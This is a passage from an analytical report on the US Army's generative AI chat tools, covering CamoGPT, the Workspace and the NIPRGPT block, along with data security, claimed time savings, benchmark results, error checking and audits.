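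The secret plan can go only into a tool on SIPRNet or another network cleared for secret data. CamoGPT has a version on SIPRNet, and the Workspace may have one by now. Retyping the plan in vaguer words would not make it safe for GenAI.mil. The Department of the Air Force also warned NIPRGPT's users that combining data can make it more sensitive, and that a collection of unclassified data can even become classified.

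The officer answers for the result, whichever tool they use. If the chatbot misquotes the regulation and the officer sends out the memo anyway, labeling it as AI-assisted does not shift the responsibility.

### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

In April 2025 the Army blocked its networks from reaching NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force had opened to the other services. About 700,000 people used NIPRGPT before it closed that December, many times the number who had used CamoGPT.

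Waterman (2025), in *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*, reported in June that the Army blocked NIPRGPT over cybersecurity and data governance. In his July interview with Breaking Defense, Garciga said the tool's security "wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and, "in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data". He praised the first government chatbots as a way to gain experience, and indicated that the Army had also restricted others.

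Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a broader reason was that the Army was moving from experiments to everyday use and wanted guardrails for "how we're doing AI for real".

In the FAQ it cleared for release on July 8, 2025, the Air Force maintained that NIPRGPT was secure. It cited the tool's authority to operate, independent security assessments, and extensive tests by a certified Pentagon red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

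Both services could have been right, because the Air Force was vouching for the system's defenses, while the Army was worried at least partly about personal data. The Air Force prohibited users from entering such data into NIPRGPT, but terms of use do not stop someone from uploading a personnel file. The Army has not published evidence of a leak or said whether soldiers had entered personal data. Users of CamoGPT and the Workspace can break the rules in the same way unless software screens their uploads.

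The block also conflicts somewhat with Garciga's 2024 memorandum, which discouraged commands from imposing bans and advised developers to use "accreditation reciprocity", in which one organization accepts another's security approval without repeating the review. That advice did not oblige the Army to accept the Air Force's approval of NIPRGPT, but the tool was an obvious candidate for reciprocity.

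According to Breaking Defense, the Army blocked the older tools after the Workspace went online on May 15. But Garciga dated the decision on NIPRGPT to April, so for at least two weeks soldiers on Army networks had neither NIPRGPT nor its Army-wide replacement. They could still use CamoGPT, and some already had Ask Sage accounts.

### AI inside other software

Garciga was confident in the Workspace but less so in the rest of the Army's software. Palantir, SAP, Salesforce and other suppliers were adding generative AI features to products the Army already used, and "everybody's doing that a little bit differently", he told Breaking Defense. A clerk might send personal data to a language model by clicking a new button in a familiar program. The 2024 memorandum advises system owners to make it easy for users to see which systems rely on generative AI, but this is hard if a supplier can add a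 feature in a routine update.

His office was working with suppliers and changing service-level agreements so that Army data stayed secure and the right safeguards were switched on. Because the Army has so many programs, he said, "I'm sure we're going to miss some things." He also thought the federal government was "a little bit behind the curve" in updating its laws and policies for language models.

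A year later, Salesforce, one of these suppliers, said that the Pentagon and the Army's Human Resources Command had formally approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). That command handles soldiers' personnel records, so a language model may come to process them without anyone pasting them into a chatbot.

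Suppliers had also built Anthropic's Claude models into military systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the military 180 days to remove the company's products (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work within the same period. That would include BigBear.ai's work on the Workspace, but no public account names the Workspace or CamoGPT as affected. The clearest effect on soldiers' chatbots is that Claude never joined GenAI.mil. The court rulings have not changed this, because a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

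## How reliable are the tools, and how much work do they save?

The tools probably save a good deal of time on repetitive paperwork, but no published error rate exists for CamoGPT or the Workspace in everyday Army use. Most reports of savings come from officials describing their own projects, and they rarely include the time people spend checking the output.

### 300,000 personnel descriptions

The Army's best-known claim is that the Workspace updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. These descriptions define the duties, experience and background that go with a job. Chiulli, of the Army's cloud agency, made the claim in the Army's launch notice for the Workspace. By the notice's estimate, a person would need about 10 minutes to review each description, or 50,000 hours ("5.7 years") for all of them.

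The 50,000 hours are right, but the 5.7 years assume someone working around the clock. Defense One's *The Army has rolled out a generative AI workspace* (2025) stated that condition in April, but the launch notice omitted it. At 2,080 hours a year, the usual figure for a full-time job, the work would take one person 24 years, so the Army understated its own claim.

The comparison is also uneven because it includes 10 minutes of review per description on the human side and no review time on the AI side. If someone spent one minute checking each of the 300,000 results, the checking would take 5,000 hours. That would still save 90% of the work, but finishing within the week would take about 125 full-time checkers. If 1% of the descriptions contained a mistake, 3,000 entries would be wrong. The Army has published neither the actual error rate nor the number of descriptions that a person checked.

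Garciga gave SIGNAL Media a different version. He said Army Human Resources Command wanted 30,000 position descriptions updated, a job that would have taken 45 people 30 days. He said three people using the Workspace did it in under two weeks. The 30,000 descriptions may have been a separate job or an early batch of the larger one, or one of the two totals may be off by a factor of ten.

His version is more useful because it includes the number of staff. If he meant working days, the 45 people would have worked 10,800 hours, or about 22 minutes per description. Three people working ten eight-hour days would have worked 240 hours, about 98% less. But that is only 29 seconds per description, and some of that time must have gone into preparing files and prompts, so the three can't have read everything carefully. They probably checked a sample or largely trusted the output.

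### Other reported savings

Garciga also told SIGNAL Media that officials were taking an average of 35 days to triage a new Army regulation, compared with up to 120 before. This compares an average with a worst case, so the typical saving could be much smaller than 85 days.

Other claims have less detail. An Army team that plans business software won a Pentagon award in February 2026 for using language models to cut its planning time by more than 80%, according to the U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War* (2026). The team also halved the number of people in its planning sessions. The award notice doesn't name the model or compare the quality of the plans before and after. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI had greatly shortened the writing of mandatory reports to Congress. There were about 1,400 of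 these reports in 2020, so the potential saving is large, but his remark covers the whole Pentagon, not the Army's tools specifically.

An Army help desk has come closest to measuring the effect over time. It supports the software that soldiers and civilians use to manage the Army's budget and supplies, and between January and April 2026 it added a chatbot to three of those systems. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) reports that on the first system, the average time to resolve a request fell from one business day in January to 0.71 days in March. By the end of June, users had interacted with the AI more than 6,800 times across the three systems.

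A 29% drop in two months is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, made by a writer who works under contract for the command that runs the help desk. If the help desk counts the chatbot's instant answers as resolved requests, the average falls even when the human analysts work no faster. The drop is more impressive if those answers are excluded, because the analysts are left with the harder questions.

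The help desk is also aiming for at least 20% fewer requests. That target is flawed because a user who follows a wrong answer and never contacts an analyst would count as a success. Deegan gives no figure for how often the answers were correct and doesn't identify the model.

### Mistakes in two official texts

The Workspace generated its own launch notice. The notice garbles a model name as "LLM3A.3.3" and says users "will need a token to purchase a full subscription", as if a token were a voucher. Someone at the Army presumably read the text before publishing it and either missed both errors or didn't think they mattered.

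MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, then mistakenly printed one sentence of the machine-drafted press release as a quotation from Chiulli. The sentence, which describes the "transformative potential" of generative AI, is outside any quotation marks in the release, so an official was probably quoted as saying something the model wrote.

A March 2025 article from the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes CamoGPT as a platform for maintenance and logistics. Its general advice is sound. Pharathikoune warns that the tools lack human judgment and can repeat errors in their training data, and wants a subject matter expert to validate every response.

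The article suggested using CamoGPT to optimize supply convoy routes, and one of its sample prompts asked for a route plan for a battalion in mountainous terrain. A language model on its own is poorly suited to either task, because both depend on calculation and maps. Two months later, the 41st Field Artillery Brigade found that CamoGPT could not analyze terrain. A soldier who followed the article's suggestions would still have received a fluent answer and might not have noticed anything wrong with it.

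### Models that check each other

Chaillan told Breaking Defense in fall 2024 that Ask Sage tries to limit hallucinations by having models from different companies check each other's answers and by running further checks with conventional software. "You couldn't do it just with GenAI," he said. This is the vendor's own account, and it includes no error rate.

How much the method helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 5% of answers wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions, and disagreements will expose nearly all the other errors. But developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so two models may both repeat a regulation that the Army has since replaced, or rely on the same outdated file that a user uploaded. In the worst case, they fail on the same questions and the second model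 catches nothing. The check also uses more of the tokens that the unit pays for, because the second model has to process the first one's answer.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decision-making, offers some evidence on how well models judge military text. It had models look for violations of the laws of war in 27 cases and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. With a checklist written by military lawyers, the models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average and had a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Without it, agreement fell to 71.1% and the false alarm rate rose to 20%.

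The sample is small, the test did not involve Ask Sage, and legal judgments are harder than most office work. Still, the gap suggests that a model checks work much better when someone has written down what it should look for. Nobody is likely to do that for a routine memo. Conventional software could check narrower points, such as whether a cited regulation exists, but not whether the memo applies it properly.

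### Expert review

The Army relies mainly on users to catch the tools' errors, and its policy tells them to verify all outputs. At Fort Leavenworth, an Army doctrine writer used AI to generate a question for a doctrine test, and the question relied on an outdated manual. The error was caught only because the person making the test was an expert on the topic, according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026).

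Richard Creed, who directs the doctrine writers, said people would review every line a language model produces. His office is training all its writers in basic AI use and giving each division one specialist. The office has a search tool that finds historical examples in hundreds of texts, a job that could once take days. A wrong search result does little harm because the writer can check the source.

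The savings on writing itself have been modest. In one case the tool produced three paragraphs and the writers kept one sentence, which Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the officers leading the effort, called "really powerful and useful". He expects AI to speed up doctrine even if it is only "shaving at the margins". Those savings are far smaller than the 98% implied by Garciga's account of the position descriptions, partly because doctrine is harder to write than a job description, but surely also because the doctrine writers read everything the tool produces.

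Army Contracting Command has been more enthusiastic. It held two contests for ideas on using AI (Rawlinson, 2025, *Game On*). The first drew 85 entries. The second, against the Air Force, drew 225, of which the Army submitted 198. More than 1,800 people joined the training sessions. The command has uploaded key regulations to a shared CamoGPT workspace so staff can ask questions about them. One leading entry uses CamoGPT to turn a description of contracted work into a summary of the standards the contractor must meet.

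These numbers measure interest, but the command did not report how many hours the AI saved or how often it made errors. Heather Duffy, an analyst who helped run the contests, cautioned that the AI is "not always accurate". A missed requirement in a contract summary could be expensive, and someone would have to read the original document to find it, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

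Expert review also requires a reviewer who knows the subject. The doctrine writer knew it well enough to catch the outdated manual, but people often turn to a chatbot about subjects they don't know. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 2026 that such systems "can be quite unreliable" in some cases and that users risk being overconfident in them.

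### Would an Army model make fewer mistakes?

CamoGPT's Aidan Doyle expected an Army-specific model to do better. The best public test of this comes from the Army's Research and Analysis Center, which published its results for TRACLM in 2024.

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* describes how researchers collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. For the third version of TRACLM, they used a larger model to turn the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, added about 300,000 general ones, and trained a small Mistral model on the combined set.

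They also built a set of tests called MilBench. Four of its tasks have 10,000 items each and cover skills such as choosing a missing word or judging whether one sentence follows another. The fifth is a bank of 577 multiple-choice questions from courses for Army officers and West Point cadets. The researchers added two general tests to see whether Army training had damaged the models' other abilities. These are some of the scores, in percent:

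| Model | Average of all seven tests | Army question bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRACLM, version 3 | 69.20 | 69.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.02 | 70.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.06 | 72.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.69 | 60.84 |

TRACLM had the best average, and it beat the general version of Mistral 7B by 9 points on the question bank, so the Army training did help. But Llama 3, a general model of about the same size, scored 3 points higher than TRACLM on the question bank, which is the part of MilBench most like asking soldiers what they know. That gap is about 17 questions, few enough to be chance. More than half of TRACLM's lead over Llama 3 on the average comes from one task, judging whether one sentence follows another.

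Some questions in the question bank refer to missing context, and others came from outdated online study guides, which the general models may have seen in training. The researchers pointed out that a score means little if a model has already seen the questions.

One example in their article shows the kind of error that training a model on Army material can fix. They asked two models about supplying an armored brigade with "Class III" and "Class V", the Army's terms for fuel and ammunition. TRACLM got both right, but Zephyr, a general model, explained them as consumables and repair parts. Any logistics officer would notice the mistake, but it might be hard to spot in an automated summary of a hundred supply reports.

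TRACLM still hallucinated, especially as a conversation approached the limit of about 3,000 words that it could process at once. Its answers also sometimes wrongly named OpenAI as its developer. The researchers advised users to verify all outputs and urged "extreme caution" about building it into Army systems.

General models have improved a great deal since then. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models follow military rules, the strongest models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, scored above 93% in most categories. Both were already old when the results appeared in May 2026. Weaker models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B mostly scored between 69% and 84%. Even the strongest models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

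These scores aren't comparable with MilBench's, but they suggest that switching to a stronger general model may improve accuracy at least as much as training a weak one on Army text. That favors the Workspace, provided users choose well among the commercial models it offers. A model trained on Army text makes more sense for units that have to run a small model offline, which is the purpose of EdgeRunner-Camo.

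None of these tests covers the whole process of answering a question in CamoGPT or Workspace, which includes how a soldier phrases the question and which files the system retrieves. A model that passes a doctrine exam can still summarize the wrong version of a manual if the system retrieves it.

### The #CalibrateAI pilot

The Army set out to study reliability in real office work. In June 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary of the Army for data, engineering and software, announced a pilot for staff who buy equipment and write contracts. *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce* (Albon, 2024) reports that an Army review had just found that gaps in testing and security were the two biggest obstacles to wider use of AI. The review also listed 32 risks and 66 ways to reduce them.

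The pilot, #CalibrateAI, began in October 2024. The U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot program to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024) identifies the tool it used as LIGER, which LMI, a nonprofit, supplied for free. Users could query selected sets of documents and get answers with citations. The Army also wanted the pilot to flag hallucinations, according to DefenseScoop's *Army kicks off generative AI pilot to tackle drudge work, hallucinations* (2024).

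A month later the pilot became part of Project Athena, the wider study that led to the Workspace. Swanson (2024), in *#CalibrateAI/Project Athena Update*, wrote that Athena was comparing the usefulness and cost of several tools and would run until April 2025. The Army was also collecting prompts and document libraries to base the tools' answers on Army facts.

The Army launched the Workspace in May 2025, right after Athena's planned end, but no results from #CalibrateAI have appeared publicly. The Army may have measured how often LIGER made things up and how many of those errors it flagged. If so, those figures would be more relevant to office work than any exam score and would help Army units decide how much of its output to check.

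### Audits

Outside auditors haven't filled the gap. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a review of how four agencies made 13 AI purchases, including an Air Force chatbot that was probably NIPRGPT. The review didn't set out to measure the accuracy of chatbots. Officials told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation were difficult. GAO also found that the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, and the Pentagon agreed to require this.

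In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began a follow-up on earlier recommendations about AI. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026) lists five reports, on subjects such as translation technology, quantum technologies and the targeting system Maven. None of the reports' titles refers to the Army's chat tools.

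Outsiders have little information for an independent study. Many federal agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier review. When DefenseScoop asked in early 2026 how people were using GenAI.mil, it found the Pentagon "broadly unforthcoming."

By contrast, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general has examined the AI chat tools that staff use for patient care and medical notes. The *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reported a potential risk to patient safety. The Army's auditors could examine CamoGPT and the Workspace in the same way, starting with a sample of the 300,000 personnel descriptions.
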